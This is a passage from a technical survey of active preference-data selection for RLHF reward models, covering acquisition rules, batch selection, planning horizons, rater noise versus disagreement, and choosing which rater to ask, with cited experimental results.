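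The rule's second stage resembles DeltaUCB, which worked well for fine-tuning. But DeltaUCB used an existing reward model to estimate which responses were good. The implicit reward compares the language model with its starting version, so it is zero for every response when training begins. Early gaps in implicit reward are therefore weak evidence of differences in quality, which may be why selecting pairs with large gaps didn't help.

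The rule did seem to stabilize training for one weak model, Gemma-2B, on prompts about harmlessness. With random pairs, the model's accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points under one judge and 12.4 under another, but it hardly changed with pairs from the rule. However, each average comes from three runs, so a single collapsed run can dominate it. The opposite happened under one judge with Llama-3.2-3B on general instructions, where accuracy fell by 9.4 points with the rule and rose by 1.1 with random pairs.

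Collapsed runs also show that win rates can be misleading. In one Gemma-2B run, every sampled response was eventually empty, yet the model's win rate according to the judge rose above 70%. A developer who compares selection rules only by scores from the judge that supplied the labels could choose a rule that makes the model worse.

Choosing pairs also made each cycle of buying labels and updating the model take 20.2 times as long, at 181 seconds instead of 9. Oh and colleagues consider this hard to justify, but how much it matters depends on the price of labels. At $3 an hour for the processor, the extra time costs about 14 cents per cycle, or about a fifth of a cent per label with the 64-label batches used in their experiments. A developer paying $1 for each human label would break even by saving about 0.2% of them. Labels from an AI judge may cost less than a fifth of a cent each, so the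 extra computation could cost more than the labels. With human raters, the lack of a consistent gain is a stronger objection than the extra time.

The benefit of choosing may also depend on how well the model represents its own uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated control tasks rather than language. They used synthetic labels with errors in roughly 5% to 15% of cases. The next table shows how much each method gained when mutual information chose its 60 comparisons instead of chance. The score summarizes how well the reward model predicted held-out answers over the whole run:

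| How the reward model represented uncertainty | Gain from choosing |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 |
| Laplace approximation over the whole network | 0.04 |
| Sampling versions of the last layer | 0.03 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off parts of one network) | −0.02 |

Choosing comparisons rather than picking them at random raised the score of PreferenceEKF, the paper's filter over 200 directions, by only about 0.01, which was not statistically significant. PreferenceEKF may gain little from choosing because it already learns quickly from random comparisons. With chosen comparisons, it scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, so even with random comparisons it scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble did with chosen ones. As in the mini-golf study, improving the model raised scores more than improving the choice of comparisons.

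The choice of rule mattered too, since PreferenceEKF did no better than random selection when it used two other common rules, disagreement between sampled models and maximum entropy. When Zhou and Biyik used the learned reward models to train control policies, the policies performed about equally well regardless of the method. A planner could therefore improve a reward model's predictions without improving the behavior of policies trained with it.

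### Why similar rules had different results

InfoMax picks the comparison with the widest interval for the choice probability. The rule in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* is almost the same, but it picks the comparison with the largest variance in that probability. Google DeepMind reported a large improvement with its rule, whereas InfoMax performed about as well as random selection in reward modeling and worse in fine-tuning.

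The results probably differ partly because the studies drew their responses from different sources. In the Google DeepMind experiments, all 16 responses to a prompt came from the language model being trained, so an uncertain pair was usually relevant to what that model might do next. Melikidze and colleagues used responses from 30 models of very different quality, and InfoMax, which selects uncertain pairs, favored the erratic models. A developer could reduce this problem by removing responses that the model being trained would never produce.

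The labels also had different uses. In fine-tuning, Melikidze and colleagues trained the language model directly on the labeled pairs, so each pair had to be both informative to label and useful to train on. The Google DeepMind system largely separated these roles. It collected labels on uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then trained the language model on the pairs it had labeled and on the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest among the 16. These highest-lowest pairs had large gaps in estimated quality, like those that DeltaUCB favors, but needed no additional labels from the rater.

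Oh and colleagues also used the labeled pairs directly, so their negative result is weak evidence about rules for training a separate reward model. For example, DeltaQwen had the highest gain in fine-tuning but by far the lowest in reward modeling, probably because a reward model that sees only two language models' responses learns little about other models' responses.

Finally, the studies used different baselines. Google DeepMind measured its main reported saving against offline RLHF with random pairs, while the other studies used the same training procedure for random selection as for the selection rules. Cercola and colleagues did this while training a reward model on responses from the current language model, so their experiment most closely matches the question of which comparisons to choose, but it is also one of the smallest.

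### Planning with the wrong objective

A planner maximizes whatever value u the developer gives it, so a longer horizon can't correct a poor choice of u. For example, double Thompson sampling aims to find good responses, and the two responses in its comparisons scored 4.86 and 4.58 on average. A planner with the same objective might find the best responses sooner and use even more of the budget on comparisons between nearly equal ones. The reward model would then learn even less about bad responses.

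Similarly, a planner that aimed to reduce the ensemble's uncertainty could use many more comparisons on erratic small models. Melikidze and colleagues also measured uncertainty with an ensemble that was separate from the final reward model. A planner would use each imagined answer to predict how the ensemble learns, while the developer cares about how the final reward model learns from the same labels.

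A better objective would focus on responses the trained language model is likely to produce. The acquisition function of Ellis and colleagues can target comparisons between these responses. Developers should test such an objective with a one-step rule before trying a longer horizon, because a one-step test takes much less computation and would show whether the objective is useful.

The best objective may also change as the budget runs down, which a planner could take into account. Cercola and colleagues found that an even mixture of exploration and exploitation did best with 1,400 labels, while pure exploitation did best with 3,500. They suggest that exploration becomes less useful once the reward model is accurate enough. But with 1,400 labels, the even mixture beat pure exploitation by only 0.4 percentage points, which is far too little to show that the best setting had changed.

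### Choosing 64 comparisons together

Google DeepMind and Melikidze and colleagues collected labels in batches of 64 comparisons, one for each prompt. Their rules scored the pairs for each prompt separately, without considering what the reward model would learn from the other 63 comparisons. Choosing the comparisons in a batch together may therefore be the most practical kind of planning.

Suppose that for every prompt, the developer can compare two responses that differ only in length or two that differ only in tone. The effect of length on the reward is the same for every prompt, and so is the effect of tone. The first has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 8. A rule that scores each prompt separately chooses the length comparison all 64 times. If every answer has a forecast close to 50%, the formulas for a linear reward model give a variance after n answers of

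s² / (1 + n·s²/4).

The variance for length falls to 0.06, but the variance for tone remains 8. Splitting the batch evenly would bring both to about 0.12, reducing the total from 8.06 to 0.25.

Real batches are less repetitive, because the most uncertain pair usually differs from prompt to prompt. Still, pairs from many prompts may test the same preference about length or caution. Building the batch greedily, as described earlier, avoids these duplicates if the developer updates the variances after adding each pair. With 64 prompts and 16 responses each, this takes about 250,000 scores, or a quarter of a second at the earlier rate. The updates don't depend on the answers in this linear approximation, so the developer doesn't have to simulate any. Every pair in the batch also already exists, whereas longer plans include pairs that don't exist yet.

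### Planning for responses that don't exist yet

In online training, the language model changes after every batch and generates new responses for the next one. A plan to compare two specific responses later may be useless if the model no longer produces anything like them. The Google DeepMind team notes that a comparison's value also changes as labels arrive, because the reward model may learn to predict its outcome.

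The design of these experiments ruled out some plans. In the earlier choice between A and B, one vote had no value, but two could justify a switch. Both Google DeepMind and Melikidze and colleagues collected only one comparison per prompt, so a planner could not have asked for a second vote on the same pair and could only have looked for similar information in other prompts.

A developer could plan one batch ahead by having the current language model answer the next 64 prompts and using its responses to approximate those the updated model will give. This is plausible for the next batch because the model changes only a little between batches. But 20,000 labels make up more than 300 batches, and the current responses may differ greatly from those near the end. A longer plan would have to choose types of comparisons, such as long against short responses, rather than specific pairs.

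Keeping the same responses throughout would make planning easier but could make the comparisons less useful. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared two sources of response pairs. After three rounds, the trained model had a win rate of 92.5% when both responses came from the current model, and 91.7% when one came from the previous round's model and the other from the original model. The average reward was also clearly higher with current responses. Zhang, Tang and colleagues suggest that older responses often make the comparisons too easy.

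The changing supply of responses also gives developers a reason to plan ahead. A few unlucky labels can train the language model away from a good type of response before the reward model has learned enough about it. Suppose the language model uses a certain style in 10% of its responses. Among 16 responses to a prompt, there is an 81% chance that at least one uses it. If training lowers the rate to 1%, the chance falls to 15%, and at 0.1% it is under 2%. The developer then has few opportunities to correct the mistake. A planner that assumed a fixed set of responses would not account for this risk.

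Zhang, Tang and their colleagues address this problem without a multi-step plan. Their method, DEPO, adds a bonus to the training objective for responses that past comparisons cover poorly. The bonus uses much the same interval width as optimal design, but in DEPO the width affects which responses the language model generates rather than which existing pairs the developer buys.

After three rounds, DEPO raised the win rate from 72.5% to 74.1% on prompts like those in training and from 91.2% to 92.8% on general prompts, compared with online DPO without a bonus. Two earlier kinds of bonus had results in between. The gains are small, and the same preference model supplied the training labels and judged the results. The experiment suggests that a developer can keep useful responses available by adjusting how the language model trains, without forecasting how it will change over many batches.

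## Evidence from human raters: noise and disagreement

In most of the experiments so far, a simulation or another model supplied the answers, all from one hidden reward function. People give conflicting labels for two reasons. Rater noise is randomness in one person's answers to the same comparison, and rater disagreement is stable differences between people in what they prefer. Repeating a question averages out noise but can leave disagreement unchanged.

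### What repeated questions average out

A rater who clicks the wrong button will probably choose correctly next time, while a rater who likes short responses will choose the short one again. Suppose a developer wants to know how large the reward gap between two responses is for the average person, and raters report the gap as a number. Let σ² be the variance of the noise and d² the variance of personal preferences around the average. If k raters give n reports in total, divided equally among them, the average report has an error variance of

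d²/k + σ²/n.

If the variance between raters and the variance within each rater's reports are both 1, averaging four reports from one rater leaves an error variance of 1.25, while averaging one report from each of four raters leaves 0.5. Even a thousand reports from one rater can't bring the error variance below 1.

If every report comes from a different rater, only the sum d² + σ² affects the result, so the developer can't tell from the data how much of the conflict is noise. To find out, the developer has to ask some raters the same question twice, preferably far enough apart that they don't remember their first answer.

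Researchers distinguish noise from meaningful disagreement in slightly different ways. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as any unwanted variation that hides the true label, including the effects of unclear guidelines. Repeating a comparison may not remove noise caused by unclear guidelines. If the instructions don't say whether length matters, a rater who guesses that it does will probably guess the same way again.

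### How often raters disagree, and about what

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if the raters disagreed about which response was better, but left out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

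| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa (0 = chance, 1 = full agreement) | 0.268 | 0.389 |

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites three RLHF projects from 2020 to 2022 that found disagreement 23% to 37% of the time, yet modeled all the feedback as if it came from one person.

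These rates alone don't show that people want different things. If all raters had the same preferences and each picked the better response 88% of the time, four raters would still not be unanimous on 40% of pairs. Cases where raters strongly prefer opposite responses are harder to explain as errors, but they are much less common.

The reasons for the conflicts are better evidence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, which can overlap. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the diverging pairs from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Prompts with more than one valid reading contributed to about a fifth of the pairs from each dataset, and errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. They conclude that most of the conflicts come from individual taste rather than rater error. This is plausible,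 but it relies on researchers judging why other people chose as they did. A rater who chose the shorter response might choose the longer one tomorrow, and only asking again would show whether the preference was stable.

Standard reward models don't detect these conflicts. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes gave the response it scored higher a 79% chance of winning when raters agreed, and 66% when most raters had called the pair a tie. Its predictions for diverging pairs were much like those for pairs with high agreement. Training on every individual answer lowered the 79% and 66% figures to 67% and 58% but didn't solve the problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response, and it was 16 percentage points more likely than standard reward models to correctly tell a diverging pair from an agreed one. An acquisition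 rule could use such a model to avoid paying repeatedly for a comparison that will always divide people.

Disagreement also makes it unclear what the reward model should learn. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a blunt response by 2 units of reward and 40% prefer a cautious one by 4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the blunt response wins 54% of votes, although the cautious one has the higher average reward by 0.4. Collecting more votes would make the 54% estimate more precise but would not reveal this difference. In their survey, Liu and colleagues ask whether the target should be an average utility, one for each subgroup, one for each person, or some robust combination. The developer has to choose before planning, because a planner needs a definition of u.

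### How real answers depart from the formula

Researchers have long known that the Bradley-Terry model is too simple. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of simulated raters to test how well robot-learning algorithms cope with human failings. A common extension of the formula multiplies the reward gap by a rationality parameter β, so that a rater with β = 0 guesses and one with a very large β almost never errs. Each rater in B-Pref compares two short clips of a robot's behavior, and each departs from a perfect rater in one way:

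- A stochastic rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1.
- A mistaken rater gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however large the gap.
- A rater who skips refuses to answer when neither clip shows the desired behavior.
- A rater who allows ties calls two clips equal when their rewards are close.
- A short-sighted rater gives each moment 10% less weight than the one after it. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry 65% of the weight.

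One study tested two algorithms on four simulated robot tasks, with ten runs per setting. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently when the raters' answers were correct, including when raters could skip a comparison or declare a tie. They often did badly with stochastic or mistaken raters. On a difficult walking task, ties and skips were more useful than forced choices from a perfect rater.

These departures matter for planning because the planner has to predict raters' answers. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that A is better than B by 5, and otherwise B is better by 5. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, one vote for B lowers the 90% to 6%, because a rater would almost never get such an easy comparison wrong. If raters slip 10% of the time, the vote should lower it only to 51%. A planner using the plain formula would make every later choice on that branch as if B were almost certainly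 better, when the odds are about even.

Ties also enlarge the planning tree. A full plan for four comparisons includes 40 pairs when there are three possible answers, and 15 when there are two. Asking more people doesn't necessarily correct for raters' short-sightedness, because they may all share it. All the B-Pref raters share one true reward function, so the benchmark covers noise and bias but not disagreement.

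Even if each rater follows the formula exactly, no single model of this kind can represent a mixture of different raters, according to a 2025 proof by Shirali and colleagues that Freedman and colleagues cite. For example, suppose A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1. Half of the raters have β = 3 and the other half guess. A then beats B 73% of the time, as B does C, and A beats C 75% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry model that fits the first two figures predicts 88% for the third. A planner using that model would therefore overestimate how reliably raters pick the better of two options that are far apart in value.

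### The two-vote plan with raters who disagree

In the earlier example with a normally distributed belief, the developer favored A by 0.5, the gap had a variance of 0.5, and the rater noise had a variance of 1. One vote was worth nothing, and a plan for two votes was worth about 0.034. Now suppose each answer comes from a new rater, whose own preference differs from the average by a random amount with variance 1. The developer still wants the option that is better on average.

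Each answer now has a total noise variance of 2. Two votes for B occur 17% of the time and lower the expected gap only to −0.06, so the plan is worth about 0.010. It is worthwhile if the penalty per comparison is below about 0.007, whereas the threshold before was 0.025.

If the same rater answers twice, that rater's personal preference affects both votes. Both votes then go to B 24% of the time, but the expected gap stays at +0.06, so the developer should pick A regardless of the votes and the plan has no value.

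| Who answers | Value of two votes | Value of unlimited votes | Actual gain if the planner ignores disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters with identical preferences | 0.034 | 0.100 | 0.034 |
| A new rater each time | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| The same rater each time | 0 | 0.022 | −0.013 |

A planner that ignores disagreement among raters predicts a gain of 0.034 in all three cases. In the third case it loses reward, because it treats answers that reflect one person's consistent taste as independent confirmation.

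Noise therefore both strengthens and weakens the case for planning. It can make a single answer too weak to change the developer's decision, so the developer has to look further ahead. In this example, one vote for B justifies a switch if the total noise variance is below about 0.7, but it takes two votes up to about 2.6 and at least three beyond that. However, a longer plan also repeats any error in the assumed model of the answers at every branch, and here a wrong assumption about who is answering makes a beneficial plan harmful.

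The first effect is much weaker for a reward model that supports thousands of decisions. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 pairs per unit of estimated gap, the first answer was worth 50 units of reward, and with new raters who disagree it is worth about 31. This one-step value remains well above zero, so a myopic rule would still request the label.

### A test on crowd-sourced labels

Zhou and Biyik ran most of their experiments with synthetic labels, but also tried labels that Yuan and colleagues collected from crowd workers in 2023. They again compared five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty, including their own filter, PreferenceEKF. No method did better with comparisons it chose than with random ones, and none predicted the held-out labels well.

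This result is unsurprising for PreferenceEKF, because choosing comparisons had barely helped it with synthetic labels either. The ensemble's result is more informative, because choosing comparisons had clearly improved its predictions on the synthetic labels. Zhou and Biyik think the likely cause is that the crowd's labels mix several preferences. They designed PreferenceEKF to learn from one person, and its belief is a single bell curve, which can't represent two groups with opposite preferences.

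The test can't confirm this explanation. It didn't include labels from a single person on the same tasks, so ordinary mistakes could have had the same effect as disagreement. It also didn't test planning directly, because all the rules were one-step rules. The mini-golf study by Bıyık and colleagues gives the explanation some support. Each of its ten participants had a separate reward model, and chosen questions did beat random ones, but the task was also much simpler.

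If mixed preferences were the cause, a longer horizon would not have helped, because the planner would have simulated future answers as if they all came from one person, when they would really have come from many people.

### Choosing who answers

A developer who knows something about the raters can choose which rater to ask as well as which pair to show. A less reliable rater can be more informative. If a rater has rationality β, one answer provides Fisher information of β²p(1 − p) about the gap between two rewards, where p is the chance that the rater picks the better response. For a given gap, this is highest when β times the gap is about 2.4, which makes p about 92%. If the gap is 1, a rater with β = 10 provides only about 1% as much information about its size as one with β = 2.4. The more reliable rater would almost always choose the same response whether the gap was 1 or 3, whereas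 the other rater's occasional mistakes are evidence that the gap is small.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, turned this into a one-step rule. For a randomly drawn pair, the rule selects the rater whose answer should bring the learned reward function closest to the truth. They tested it on restaurants with three features and 21 simulated raters, whose β ranged from 0 to 4, with 100 questions per run and 100 runs. The rule beat choosing raters at random, always choosing the most rational rater, and always choosing one with β = 1. It selected reliable raters first, whose answers helped show which features people liked, and noisier ones later, whose answers helped show how much people liked them.

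Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the pair and the rater together. They allow a rater's β to depend on the topic, since a lawyer may judge legal answers well and music recommendations badly. Their rule is the greedy D-optimal rule from earlier with an added factor of β², so it chooses the combination with the highest

β²p(1 − p) · s²,

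where s² is the variance of the reward gap.

They tested the rule in a simulation with 10,000 candidate pairs, 20 raters and 1,000 labels. They also tested it on PRISM, where they turned people's scores into 42,306 comparisons and sorted the raters into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. With 5,000 labels, they trained a linear reward model on features from a Gemma model with seven billion parameters. The table gives the error in the simulated reward parameters, the average accuracy on nine sets of outside test pairs, and the average human score of the response that each reward model picked from two to four candidates:

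| What the rule chooses | Error in simulation | Accuracy on outside tests | Human score, batches of 50 | Human score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair and rater | 1.25 | 68.3% | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Pair only | 1.48 | 63.7% | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Rater only | 2.16 | 64.0% | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither (random) | 3.30 | 62.7% | 68.7 | 69.3 |

In the simulation, most of the improvement came from choosing pairs. On PRISM, choosing only pairs produced worse picks than random selection at both batch sizes, while choosing both pairs and raters produced better picks than random selection, by 1.0 and 0.5 points. These results are a reason to model the raters before refining the choice of pairs, although the gains in human scores are small.

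The PRISM test may also make the method look better than it is. Liu and colleagues estimated the raters' rationality beforehand and then treated the estimates as known, so the test doesn't count the data needed for those estimates. They also say the preferences in this test follow their own rater model. If they drew the answers from that model, the simulated raters differed only in how noisy they were, as the method assumes.

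β can represent only differences in noise between raters. Suppose that most raters like detailed responses and a few consistently prefer short ones. A model with a single reward function can only treat the minority as guessing, so it will give them a β close to zero. Because the score contains β², the rule will then almost never select them. Freedman and colleagues similarly warn that biased estimates of rationality could lead a system to ask some groups too rarely and exclude their perspectives. Liu and colleagues proved that, when raters differ in noise level, the most rational rater isn't always the most informative. They suggest on this basis that raters from outside the law can add valuable insights on legal questions, but the proof doesn't cover differences in perspective.

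Their rule looks only one step ahead, and they didn't compare it with a planner. Planning takes more computation when the rule chooses raters as well as pairs. With 10,000 pairs and 20 raters, there are 200,000 options at each step, so an exhaustive two-step search would require computing 80 billion scores, or about 22 hours at a million scores a second.

Freedman and colleagues used a multi-step planner. In their main test, each day a system either recommends one of three conferences to a student or asks one of three professors to compare two kinds of paper. It never observes how useful a recommendation was. The professors have the same preferences but β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The planner, a Monte Carlo tree search, decides whether to recommend or ask, and whom to ask, but the kinds of paper to compare are picked at random.

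Across 20 problems, with 25 runs of 1,000 days each, the planner earned more reward than random choices or fixed schedules that asked questions for the first 50, 100 or 200 days. It also learned the usefulness of each kind of paper more accurately. However, the fixed schedules were a weak comparison because they relied on the professor with β = 0.01, who would pick a paper type worth 8 over one worth 1 only 52% of the time.

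A second comparison kept the planner but assigned the professor at random. This version earned less and usually failed to identify the best conference. The comparison shows the value of choosing the rater but doesn't measure the value of planning, because both versions planned ahead. Freedman and colleagues describe the rule of Barnett and colleagues as a one-step approximation to their own method, but they didn't include a one-step rule among their baselines. Part of the planner's advantage also came from deciding when to stop asking and start recommending, which a developer with a fixed budget of labels doesn't have to decide.

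Planning could help more if the developer doesn't yet know which raters are reliable. Suppose a new rater is equally likely to be careful, with 90% of answers correct, or to be guessing. An answer to an evenly matched comparison then provides 0.12 bits about which response is better. A test question with a known answer provides none, so a developer using a one-step rule that scores only information about rewards would never ask it. But if the rater passes, later answers provide 0.20 bits each, and if the rater fails, the developer can switch to another rater. On average, this adds about 0.06 bits to each later answer, so roughly two more questions make up for the information lost by asking the test question.

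Real raters' reliability is harder to measure than in this example. When Freedman and colleagues estimated β for two simulated raters from runs of 1,000 steps, the typical error was about 0.25 on a scale where the better rater had a β of 1. Giving every new rater the same short test at the start would also provide much of the benefit of test questions without a tree search.
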